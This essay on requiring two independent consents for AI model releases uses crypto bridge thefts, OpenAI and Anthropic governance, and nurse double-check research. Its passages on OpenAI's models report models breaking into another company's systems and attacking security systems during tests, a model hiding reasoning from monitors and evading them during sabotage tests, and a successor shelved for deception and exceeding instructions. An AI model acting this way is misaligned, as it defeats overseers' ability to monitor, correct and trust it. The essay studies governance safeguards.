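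The committee is itself a small multi-signature system. If it has four members, each available the same 95% of the time, and requires three votes, at least three members would be available 98.6% of the time. The chief executive would be available 95% of the time. Most delays from absence would therefore come from the chief executive, although disagreement within the committee could still cause many other delays.

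These figures hold only if the keys fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single event, such as a flaw in software that all the key holders use, compromises every key at once. The chance that a thief gets enough keys in a 3-of-5 system then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%, and adding more keys cannot bring it below 1%.

### Ronin and the leftover permission

Ronin is a blockchain network built by Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked tokens from the "bridge" that moved funds between Ronin and another blockchain. Blockworks' *Sky Mavis' Ronin Network Bridge Exploited for Over $625M* put the loss at roughly $625 million.

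A withdrawal from Ronin needed five of nine signatures. If each key had independently had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing five or more would have been about one in 30,000. But one company, Sky Mavis, controlled four of the nine keys. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that attackers got into the company's systems through a single employee, which gave them four of the five signatures they needed.

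The fifth signature came through an old permission. In November 2021, when the network was very busy, a separate organisation called the Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Sky Mavis could therefore produce all five signatures, and so could anyone who broke into the company. Nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user complained of being unable to withdraw funds.

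According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the bridge required five signatures because some of the computers that held keys had trouble keeping up with the network, and a higher threshold would have caused delays. After the theft, Ronin raised the requirement to eight of nine. If each key were available 95% of the time, the new rule would leave the bridge unable to act about 7% of the time, compared with about 0.003% under the old rule. Ronin also set out to add more key holders, which deals more directly with the problem of one company holding so many keys.

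The leftover permission is the part of this story a company could most easily repeat. A safety committee might let the chief executive's office approve minor updates on its behalf during a busy month. If the committee forgets to withdraw the permission, and no one has defined "minor" carefully, the chief executive could later give both consents without breaking any rule.

### Bybit and the false screen

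Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, was robbed through a transaction that its own signers approved. On February 21, 2025, thieves took ether worth $1.46 billion, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

Bybit was making what looked like a routine transfer from its offline wallet to an account it used for daily business. Cyfrin, a security firm, describes the wallet as 3-of-6, meaning three of its six keyholders had to sign. The signers reviewed the transfer through software from an outside supplier. Attackers had already broken into a developer's computer at the supplier and altered the software, so the signers saw a legitimate transaction but approved a different one.

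The signers also had hardware devices that held their keys, and Cyfrin reports that these showed the real transaction. The signers approved it without checking the details there. The devices gave them a separate source of evidence, but the ordinary screen was easier to read and had presumably been right every time before.

Bybit also had an automated system for spotting suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction can appear normal when attackers have obtained its approval by deception. A general drawback of relying on signatures is that once the right people have signed, everyone later in the process has less reason to ask questions.

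The three Citibank employees misunderstood an accurate screen, while the screen at Bybit showed false information. Adding a seventh key holder or requiring four signatures would have helped little in either case if the extra person had relied on the same information.

### Three tests for a release rule

These cases suggest three tests for a dual consent rule. The second signer should see the underlying facts, people with separate interests should hold the keys, and the company should be able to replace a lost key.

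A committee that receives only the launch team's summary is in much the same position as Citibank's approver. Its staff should be able to use the model the company intends to release, read the raw test results and repeat a few tests of their choice. They should also ask at least one question the launch team did not set out to answer. A simple check of that kind, comparing money in with money out, could have prevented Citibank's mistake.

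Bybit's signers had access but did not use it, so a rule could require the committee to record which results its staff checked against the original data before it consents. The company also needs to make sure it releases the version the committee approved. Engineers can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), and the publishing system can block any file whose fingerprint differs from the approved one. The fingerprint would not cover the filters and usage limits around the model, so staff would have to check those separately.

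To check whether separate interests control the two consents, a company can list the single events that could plausibly go wrong and count how many consents each would produce. This is a better guide than the number of names on an approval form. At Ronin, one break-in produced all five signatures needed. At an AI developer, the event might be a stolen administrator account, an instruction from the chief executive to shared staff, or a funding round that makes everyone on both sides richer if the launch goes ahead. If any one of these could produce both consents, the company's rule is closer to requiring one consent than two.

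This test covers practical access as well as formal independence. Committee directors might have no financial interest in a launch but still let an assistant who works for the chief executive enter their approvals. A company should periodically check who can actually enter each consent and cancel any permission that is no longer needed.

Under a 2-of-2 rule, one key holder's illness can stop every release unless someone else can use that key. Suppose each key holder is available 95% of the time and has a deputy who is equally available but may act only when the key holder cannot be reached. The chance that a release is stuck because a signer is missing falls from 9.75% to about 0.5%. The chance that both consents are compromised stays at 0.25%, because only one person can use each key at a time.

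Without the restriction on deputies, either the main key holder or the deputy could sign at any time. An attacker would then have two people to try for each key, and the chance of compromising both consents would rise to about 0.95%. A chief executive who disliked the committee's answer could also seek approval from a friendlier deputy. The rule should set how long a key holder must be out of reach before a deputy takes over, and a refusal should not count as being out of reach.

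A two-person rule should also bar each key holder from choosing the other's replacement. A chief executive who chooses the committee's substitutes could use a vacancy to gain a second key. The board could instead name deputies before anyone knows which release they might have to judge.

A deputy who has never done the job may not be much use in an emergency. The Federal Reserve's compulsory leave has the side benefit of giving someone else practice at the absent employee's work for two weeks a year. A company could give its deputies similar practice by having each one take over for one real release a year, with the usual key holder out of contact.

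## Whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers already require two consents

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires dual consent for an ordinary release. OpenAI has a suitable committee, because the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company and can halt a launch. But no rule OpenAI has published requires the committee's approval before a launch. At Anthropic, the second approval comes from an employee, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve only when the company relies heavily on one particular argument about its rivals.

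OpenAI's practice may be stricter than its published rules. In court testimony, the chair of its Safety and Security Committee described launches that were delayed because the committee was still waiting for data, which suggests that management waits for the committee.

### How a release moves through OpenAI

Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The corporation builds and sells the models. The Foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board.

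OpenAI's chief executive or a designate decides whether to release a model after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports from management, but the release requires no approval from the committee or anyone else.

According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on current and future models and on what monitoring finds after a release. It therefore depends on management for the briefing, and may also depend on management to decide which releases are "major", a word the announcement doesn't define. A new version of an old model might not seem major to the people launching it, even if it had weaker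 safeguards.

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of how OpenAI restructured, points out that the framework does not reflect the split into two organisations or the powers the SSC now has. Those powers come from agreements with two state attorneys general.

### An approval right or a power to halt

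The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in return for 20 concessions. California recorded them in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's public benefit corporation may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its directors therefore may not weigh what a delay would cost the shareholders. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how the corporation handles safety and security when developing and deploying models, and it can require the corporation to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.

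A power to halt is a veto, but Not For Private Gain also refers to an "approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which sounds much more like dual consent. The coalition seems unsure how far that right goes. It writes that the SSC "supposedly" has an effective approval right, and that outsiders cannot tell what the right covers because OpenAI has not published the contract language or the board resolution setting out the committee's authority.

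Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC and heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, said shortly after the agreements that they largely confirmed powers the committee already had. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*, quotes him as saying that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". If Kolter was right, the agreements left the committee with a veto rather than creating a dual-consent rule. They also made the veto harder to take away, since OpenAI has now promised two state governments that the committee will have it.

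The agreements also gave Kolter better access to information. He sits on the Foundation's board but not the corporation's. California's memorandum lets him attend all the corporation's board meetings and see what that board receives about AI safety decisions.

On the published evidence, the SSC's formal power is best treated as a veto. The contract could prove this wrong if it specifies what happens when the launch date arrives and the committee has not answered.

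Much also depends on what counts as a safety and security issue. Suppose OpenAI wants to make its chatbot warmer and more flattering. If that is a safety issue, the corporation must consider only the mission, and the SSC can stop the change. Otherwise, management can weigh the revenue and the committee may have no say. Kolter takes a broad view, telling O'Brien that the committee's concerns include chatbots' effects on mental health as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But OpenAI has not published a definition, and management will usually be the first to classify a change.

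### What the committee has done with its power

When O'Brien asked in late 2025 whether the SSC had ever halted a release, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", as quoted in Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data "prior to final review", which also ended up delaying the model. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

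The informal delays may be more revealing than the two formal requests. If the SSC had only a veto, management could have launched while the members waited for an answer. If launches slipped because the SSC was still waiting for data, management was apparently treating the committee's final review as a required step, which is close to dual consent.

Waiting for the safety committee before a release is still only a practice, and a chief executive can abandon it without breaking any published rule, for example when a rival launches. A company that already waits would lose little by writing the requirement down, so OpenAI could probably adopt dual consent for major releases without slowing them much.

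The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may respect the committee, or the committee may have asked only for delays that management could easily accept. In the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say which models were delayed, why, or for how long. A two-month delay that the chief executive had opposed would be much stronger evidence of independence than a two-day wait for a missing test result. OpenAI could settle much of this in the annual public report that the agreements require, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose in that report when and how the SSC used its authority.

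### GPT-6 Astra

Releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was the hardest decision OpenAI had faced under its framework, because Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After the Hugging Face incident in July, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions until late August. On September 1, OpenAI announced that it had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, which it now believed were good enough. It released the model two days later.

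Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, mentions the SSC. The committee may have approved the release, asked for some of the delay, or only received a briefing. In 2024, OpenAI said publicly that the SSC had reviewed the criteria for launching its o1 model and the results of o1's safety evaluations. OpenAI could easily have included a similar sentence about Astra, a far more dangerous model.

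OpenAI's tests of Astra gave a committee plenty to judge. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

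But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Astra had more control over that reasoning than Sol and was less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past the internal monitors. OpenAI judged that better behaviour and broader monitoring outweighed the drawback. An informed director could have agreed, or asked for a few more weeks of work on catching a model that hides its reasoning.

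The SSC also could not have relied on a checklist. The existing Preparedness Framework did not set out safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached that level. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical before making the update. The company chose the safeguards and judged whether they were sufficient at about the same time. A second opinion is most valuable in a case like this, because the people who want to launch set the only standard available.

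### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

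OpenAI has not made public who decided to stop the launch. Jain, who explained the decision, works for management, and neither account mentions the SSC. Most likely, management saw the test results and stopped the launch itself. If so, OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a planned product, but the episode is evidence about the chief executive's veto, not the committee's, which is tested only when the committee refuses a release that the chief executive wants.

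The SSC may still have had an influence, because a management team that expects a refusal may withdraw a model before the committee meets. Outsiders cannot distinguish this from a case in which management would have withdrawn the model anyway. The company could help by recording, for each model it withdraws, whether the committee had already seen the evidence and what it had said.

Jackson approves of the decision but objects that a private company should not make it. Requiring two consents would not answer that objection, since the chief executive and the safety committee would both still be part of OpenAI.

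### What Anthropic's two signatures now cover

Since at least October 2024, Anthropic has sent decisions under its policy to the same two signatories, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. They remain the signatories under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, but what they decide has changed a good deal.

The first version of the policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2024 version was more flexible about how to test models and meet the standards, but Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The two signatories therefore had to use judgement in applying the rule, but they could not release a model that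 clearly lacked the required safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It dropped the unconditional commitment, arguing that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. It still promises to delay in narrower cases, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the company assesses in a Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and the chief executive and the officer decide whether that assessment is adequate.

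Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is reasonable, but the change gives the same two people much more discretion and makes it matter more that no outsider has to consent. An employee can refuse by pointing to a rule that fixes the answer in advance, but when the answer depends on weighing benefits against risks, the employee has to tell the chief executive that their judgement is wrong.

### When Anthropic's board and Trust have to approve

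Version 3.4 gives the board and the Trust different roles for different decisions:

- **Ordinary Risk Reports.** The chief executive and the officer approve the report, then promptly share it with the board and the Trust along with their decisions and the internal feedback.
- **Reports that lean on marginal risk.** The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report when "marginal risk analysis", the argument about rivals' models, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.
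- **Outside review.** The Trust can require an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. The company only has to consult the board about that choice. Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust these powers in April, together with a right to regular briefings.
- **Changes to the policy.** The board must approve them, and the company must consult the Trust.

Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model could help a small team make a chemical weapon, and that its filters stop most but not all such requests. If the company argues that the filters make the remaining risk acceptable, the chief executive and the officer can approve the report alone. If its main argument is that a rival's model already gives the same help, the board and the Trust must also approve it. Requiring extra approvals in that case is sensible, because a company under commercial pressure can easily believe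 that someone else would do it anyway, and every developer can make the same argument at once.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, probably decides when that argument plays a "major role", and therefore whether the board and the Trust get a vote. Version 3.4 makes the officer responsible for judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, and it does not assign this question to the board or the Trust. If they do not get a vote, the same officer helps to approve the report. Anthropic handled a similar problem better elsewhere in the policy. Outside review becomes compulsory if a report on a highly capable model is "significantly redacted", and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that it is. Anthropic could apply the same rule to marginal risk by adding one sentence.

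Another weakness is that the board and the Trust approve reports rather than releases. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the approval rule refers only to the Risk Report. A cautious reader would still send the analysis to the board and the Trust whenever it relied on marginal risk, but someone in a hurry could argue that the policy does not require this.

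Outside review may also come too late for the board and the Trust to use when they vote. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. For now, if the Trust wanted the reviewers' opinion, it could withhold its approval until their comments arrived.

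Under the policy, the board must consult the Trust before removing the rule that requires the Trust's approval, but it could remove the rule even if the Trust objected. The Trust's main protection against this is its power to choose directors.

### What the stock listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, reported that under the company's prospectus the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Sharma (2026), who works on international AI standards, notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that one of those seats needs additional approvals. Sharma also found a board safety and risk committee in the filing. The committee helps oversee model safety and security, but it has no role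 in the approval steps in version 3.4.

The filing does not seem to have changed who approves a release. It describes case-by-case decisions in which safety assessments may lead the company to delay a model, restrict access to it, or withhold it from general use. Two days after the filing, Sharma described the same approval rule as in the July policy. Sharma also asked who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before going ahead. One answer would be a publishing system that stays locked until the Trust enters its approval, but the policy does not mention such a system.

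Anthropic's listing made the limits of the Trust's power clearer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. He also considers the Trust a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. If he is right about the votes, the Trust can refuse approval in a particular case, but it could not hold out indefinitely against founders and employees determined to change the arrangement.

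The approvals of the board and the Trust are also not fully separate, because the Trust can appoint most of the directors. Anyone who gained influence over the Trust could in time influence both bodies, so Anthropic's four approvals in a marginal-risk case are not four independent checks. Approval by the board and the Trust is still better than approval by two people in the same management team, since the chief executive alone controls neither body.

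### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers kept release decisions inside the company in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind's framework allowed a model that had reached one of its "critical capability levels" to be released generally only after an appropriate governance body, such as an internal council, had judged the safety case adequate. Microsoft left the decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. At Meta, senior leaders could approve a model, ask for more testing, or require more safeguards. xAI planned to make staff members responsible for particular risks. None of these frameworks required a board committee to approve an ordinary release. Companies revise these documents often, so the current versions may differ.

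Under Google DeepMind's rule, a model above the threshold could not go on general release until the responsible body had made a positive finding. OpenAI's published rules contain no such requirement, but OpenAI does have a committee outside the chief executive's line of command. A company with both that kind of committee and Google DeepMind's requirement would have something very close to dual consent.

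The table below sets out the published rules. Every board also has its general authority over the chief executive, including the power of dismissal.

| Developer and case | Who must say yes | Who can say no | What silence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designate | The chief executive; the SSC; the board, by reversing the decision | No published rule makes a launch wait for the SSC, though management seems to have waited in practice |
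| Anthropic, ordinary case | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them | Silence from either stops the decision; silence from the board or the Trust does not |
| Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive, the officer, the board and the Trust | Any of the four | Silence from any of them stops the decision |
| Google DeepMind (2025), above a critical capability level | An appropriate governance body | The same body | Silence from that body stops general release |
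| Microsoft and Meta (2025) | Executives or senior leaders | The same people | Silence from them stops the release; silence from the board does not |
| xAI (2025) | Management | Management | Silence from the board does not stop the release |

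## How much a second consent reduces bad releases, and what it costs

Requiring a second consent prevents some bad releases but also blocks some good ones. The size of each effect depends on how often the chief executive and the committee each make mistakes, and how often both make the same one. A simple economic model relates these error rates to the two effects. The best evidence on how often two people miss the same error comes from hospitals, where nurses have double-checked medicines since the 1960s.

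### Two reviewers in a row

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, noted that anyone who judges projects will sometimes accept a bad one or reject a good one, and compared two ways of organising the judges. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if one reviewer and then a second approve it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. For example, an inventor turned down by one firm can take the idea to another.

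Suppose two reviewers judge a project independently, and each approves it with probability p. A hierarchy, which requires both approvals, accepts the project with probability p². A polyarchy, which requires only one, accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If p is 50%, the hierarchy has a 25% chance of accepting the project and the polyarchy has a 75% chance. The hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects, but also fewer good ones.

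Dual consent is a hierarchy with two reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz also show that requiring both approvals has the same effect as letting either reviewer veto, if coordinating takes no time or effort. A committee that cannot meet in time does not satisfy that condition.

In an invented example, a company considers 100 releases, and 20 of them are bad, meaning that the key holders should refuse them. Each key holder, judging alone, would approve 30% of the bad releases and 95% of the good ones.

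If only the chief executive decides, the company makes 20 × 0.3 = 6 bad releases and refuses 80 × 0.05 = 4 good ones. If an independent committee must also consent, the number of bad releases falls to 20 × 0.3² = 1.8. The company then makes 80 × 0.95² = 72.2 good releases and refuses the other 7.8. Requiring the committee's consent therefore prevents 4.2 bad releases and blocks 3.8 more good ones.

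The chief executive and the committee need not be equally strict. The chance that both approve a release is the chief executive's probability of approving it multiplied by the committee's. A committee that approved only 10% of the bad releases and 90% of the good ones would cut bad releases to 0.6, but the company would refuse 11.6 good ones.

### When both key holders make the same mistake

Two people who judge the same release are rarely independent. Some bad releases look safe to everyone because the flaw is somewhere nobody tested, and some good ones produce an alarming test result that worries everyone. A correlation, r, can represent this. It measures how far the key holders agree beyond what the quality of the release explains. At r = 0 they judge independently, and at r = 1 the committee always gives the same answer as the chief executive. The chance that both approve becomes:

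p² + r × p(1 − p)

| Rule | Bad releases made | Good releases refused |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Two keys, r = 0 | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| Two keys, r = 0.5 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Two keys, r = 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can approve | 10.2 | 0.2 |

The committee changes the result only when the chief executive approves a release and the committee refuses. The chance of that is p(1 − p)(1 − r), so correlation reduces the number of bad releases prevented and the number of good ones blocked by the same factor. At r = 0.5, the committee prevents 2.1 bad releases instead of 4.2 and blocks 1.9 good ones instead of 3.8. A committee that rarely blocks good releases may therefore be one that agrees with the chief executive on everything, in which case it prevents few bad releases too.

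This symmetry holds only if r is the same for good and bad releases, and it may not be. The key holders might overlook the same hidden flaws but worry about different harmless flaws. If r were 0.5 for bad releases and 0 for good ones, the second key would prevent 2.1 bad releases and still block 3.8 good ones.

### When the second key is worth having

Let H be the average harm of a bad release and D the average cost of refusing a good one. D will often be the cost of a delay, since a company can bring a refused model back after more work. Before counting the cost of the reviews themselves, the second key pays if:

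4.2 × (1 − r) × H > 3.8 × (1 − r) × D

The correlation cancels out, leaving H/D > 3.8/4.2, or about 0.9. In this example, the second consent is worth requiring even if a bad release does slightly less damage than a false refusal. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derive a general condition for when a committee should require unanimity, which gives the same figure for two members.

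For other numbers, let B and G be the numbers of bad and good releases proposed, and b and g the chances that a key holder approves one of each. The ratio then has to exceed:

G × g(1 − g) ÷ [B × b(1 − b)]

The required ratio of H to D depends heavily on the share of proposals that are bad. If only one in 100 were bad, and the key holders were as accurate as before, H would have to be more than 22 times D.

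Reviews also cost money and time. The chief executive in the example approves 82 releases, 76 good and 6 bad, and the committee has to review each of them. If a review costs c, including the cost of waiting for it, the condition becomes:

H > 0.9D + 19.5c ÷ (1 − r)

Here 19.5 is 82 reviews divided by the 4.2 bad releases that an independent committee would prevent. The correlation no longer cancels out, because the company pays for every review whether or not the committee changes the decision. If a false refusal costs $10 million and a review costs $1 million, an independent committee is worth having when a bad release does at least $29 million of harm. The threshold rises to $48 million at r = 0.5 and $204 million at r = 0.9.

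The committee could save time by reviewing proposals while the chief executive was still deciding, but it would then have to review all 100. The 1988 paper describes the same tradeoff between fewer reviews and less delay.

If only one release in 100 is bad and r is 0.5, the threshold at the same prices is about $1.1 billion in damage. Few routine product updates could do that much. A model that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses would justify requiring a second consent even if bad releases were very rare and the chief executive and the committee often made the same mistakes.

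Whether a second consent is worthwhile also depends on whose losses count. Most of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on people outside the company, while most of the losses from delay fall on the company itself. A chief executive who counts only the company's losses could honestly conclude that a second consent is not worthwhile, even when it is worthwhile for society as a whole.

### When each key holder relies on the other

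So far the key holders have judged each release as they would if deciding alone. But people may behave differently when they know someone else has to approve too.

Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 paper compares hierarchies, where both reviewers must approve a project, with polyarchies, where either can approve it alone. With fixed standards, a hierarchy does relatively better as the share of bad projects rises. If reviewers can choose how strict to be, those in a hierarchy sensibly set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy, because each knows that the other will also check. In the paper's worked example with adjustable standards, the earlier result reversed, and the polyarchy earned more when most projects were bad.

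Dual consent could lose its benefit without an extreme change in the key holders' behavior. If each relaxed enough to approve 55% of bad releases instead of 30%, about 30% would get both approvals, and the company would again make 6 bad releases. This is a numerical example of the shirking that Sagan warned about in nuclear security.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) found a subtler problem with juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote decides the outcome only if every other juror votes to convict. A juror who realizes this may conclude that the eleven others must have seen signs of guilt, so a private doubt is probably mistaken. If several jurors vote to convict for this reason, the unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it appears. In the paper's model, requiring unanimity can create a high chance of convicting an innocent person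 and of acquitting a guilty one, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

A key holder under dual consent is in a similar position, because a refusal matters only if the other key holder has approved. But with just two keys, the other person's approval is not overwhelming evidence that a release is good. In the example, the chief executive approves 76 good releases and 6 bad ones. Judging for itself, the committee would refuse 5% of those good releases (3.8) and 70% of the bad ones (4.2). A committee that has doubts should therefore refuse if 4.2H is greater than 3.8D. The second key was worth having, before review costs, under the same condition, so if the rule makes sense, the committee has no strategic reason to suppress its doubts.

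The problem returns if the committee has to be unanimous. On a committee of four, each as accurate as the key holders in the example and judging independently, a member with doubts would reason that their vote matters only if the chief executive and all three colleagues have approved. Good releases in that position outnumber bad ones by about 29 to 1, so the member should vote yes unless a bad release is at least 29 times as harmful as a false refusal. If three votes out of four were enough, the same member should vote no whenever a bad release was more than about 0.65 times as harmful as a false refusal. Members therefore have much more reason to vote according to their own judgment when the committee decides by majority.

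Directors are unlikely to calculate any of this, but many will recognise the thought that if everyone else is satisfied, they must have missed something.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors also want the same outcome, while a chief executive and a safety committee may not. A chief executive who cares more about delay than about harm has a reason to approve every proposal and let the committee catch the bad ones. The committee is then the only check, and the company is back to 6 bad releases and 4 false refusals. If the committee also treats the chief executive's approval as a careful judgement and relaxes its own standards, the result will be worse. The committee should give weight to the approval only if it can see what the chief executive checked.

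### What a second nurse catches

Hospitals distinguish independent double checks from primed ones. In an independent check, each nurse works out the right drug, dose and patient without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second some of the answer, for example by saying, "This is 5 milligrams of morphine, can you check it?" The second nurse then tends to look for confirmation. The Citibank employee who wrote that the principal was "set to Wash" primed the approver in the same way.

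The evidence that double checks work is weak. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and rated three as good quality. Of those three, one found significantly fewer errors with double checks, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 studies measured whether double checks reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones.

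Older results suggest that a second check has a modest benefit. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. Errors fell by 29%, but the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested pairs of nurses with a simulated patient. Double-checking helped, but only seven of the 21 pairs that did it found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group.

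Johanna Westbrook, a patient safety researcher at Macquarie University, thinks hospitals should stop requiring most double checks. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) draws on a 2021 observational study by Westbrook and colleagues. Trained observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the patients' records.

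The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and gave nurses detailed instructions for doing it. The nurses did it for 36 doses, or 1%. For 92.5% of the doses they did a primed check instead, and for the rest an incomplete check or none. Doses with a double check had 72 errors per 100, and those without a complete one had 71. The broad definition of an error included departures from hospital procedure, so most of these errors were not dangerous.

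The comparison group had only 231 doses, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. It also provides almost no evidence about the effect of independent checks, because the nurses hardly ever made them. It is much better evidence that an organisation can require independent checks and describe them clearly without getting them.

Nurses in the same study sometimes double-checked doses when the policy did not require it. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for similar medicines that one nurse checked alone. Less experienced nurses asked for these checks more often, perhaps because they were unsure. Voluntary checks may work better than required ones, although nurses who asked for help may also have been less rushed.

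Westbrook also cites a 2024 study in which Leah Konwinski and colleagues examined an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. The rate of reported errors did not change significantly over 40 months and nearly 38,000 doses. But reported errors are a weak measure, because a mistake that neither nurse notices will often go unreported.

### A trial of checks that really were independent

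The most useful evidence for dual consent comes from a newer trial that made nurses check independently. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues put 82 nurses from two children's hospitals through two-hour simulations in pairs. Each pair gave some medicines with single checks and some with independent double checks, in random order. The researchers had planted errors among the medicines.

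One nurse checking alone found 66.3% of the errors, while two nurses checking independently found 77.7%. If their misses had been unrelated, two nurses would have found 1 − 0.337² = 88.6%, so the second nurse added only about half the improvement expected from unrelated misses. In the formula above, that is a correlation of about 0.49, almost exactly the middle case in the table.

That figure includes both errors that the two nurses would have missed anyway and errors missed through shirking, which psychologists call social loafing. The trial found signs of loafing among nurses with less than five years' experience, who caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. As a result, the second check didn't help them. They caught 73% of errors with single checks and 67% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced nurses improved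 from 63.2% to 82.5% with double checks.

Planted errors in a simulation have a right answer that a nurse can find by reading a label. A safety committee makes a harder judgement, usually from a test report that the chief executive has also read. It has more time than a nurse, but there is little reason to expect its mistakes to be less correlated with the chief executive's. Without evidence to the contrary, a company should plan on about half the benefit calculated from the p² formula.

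The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that advises hospitals, is more optimistic. ISMP's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites studies in which independent checks caught up to 95% of errors, and calculates that such a check would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%. But 95% is the top of the range, and the calculation assumes that the second person catches errors as well after the first has missed them. ISMP's reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, agrees that good studies were scarce but defends selective use of the checks.

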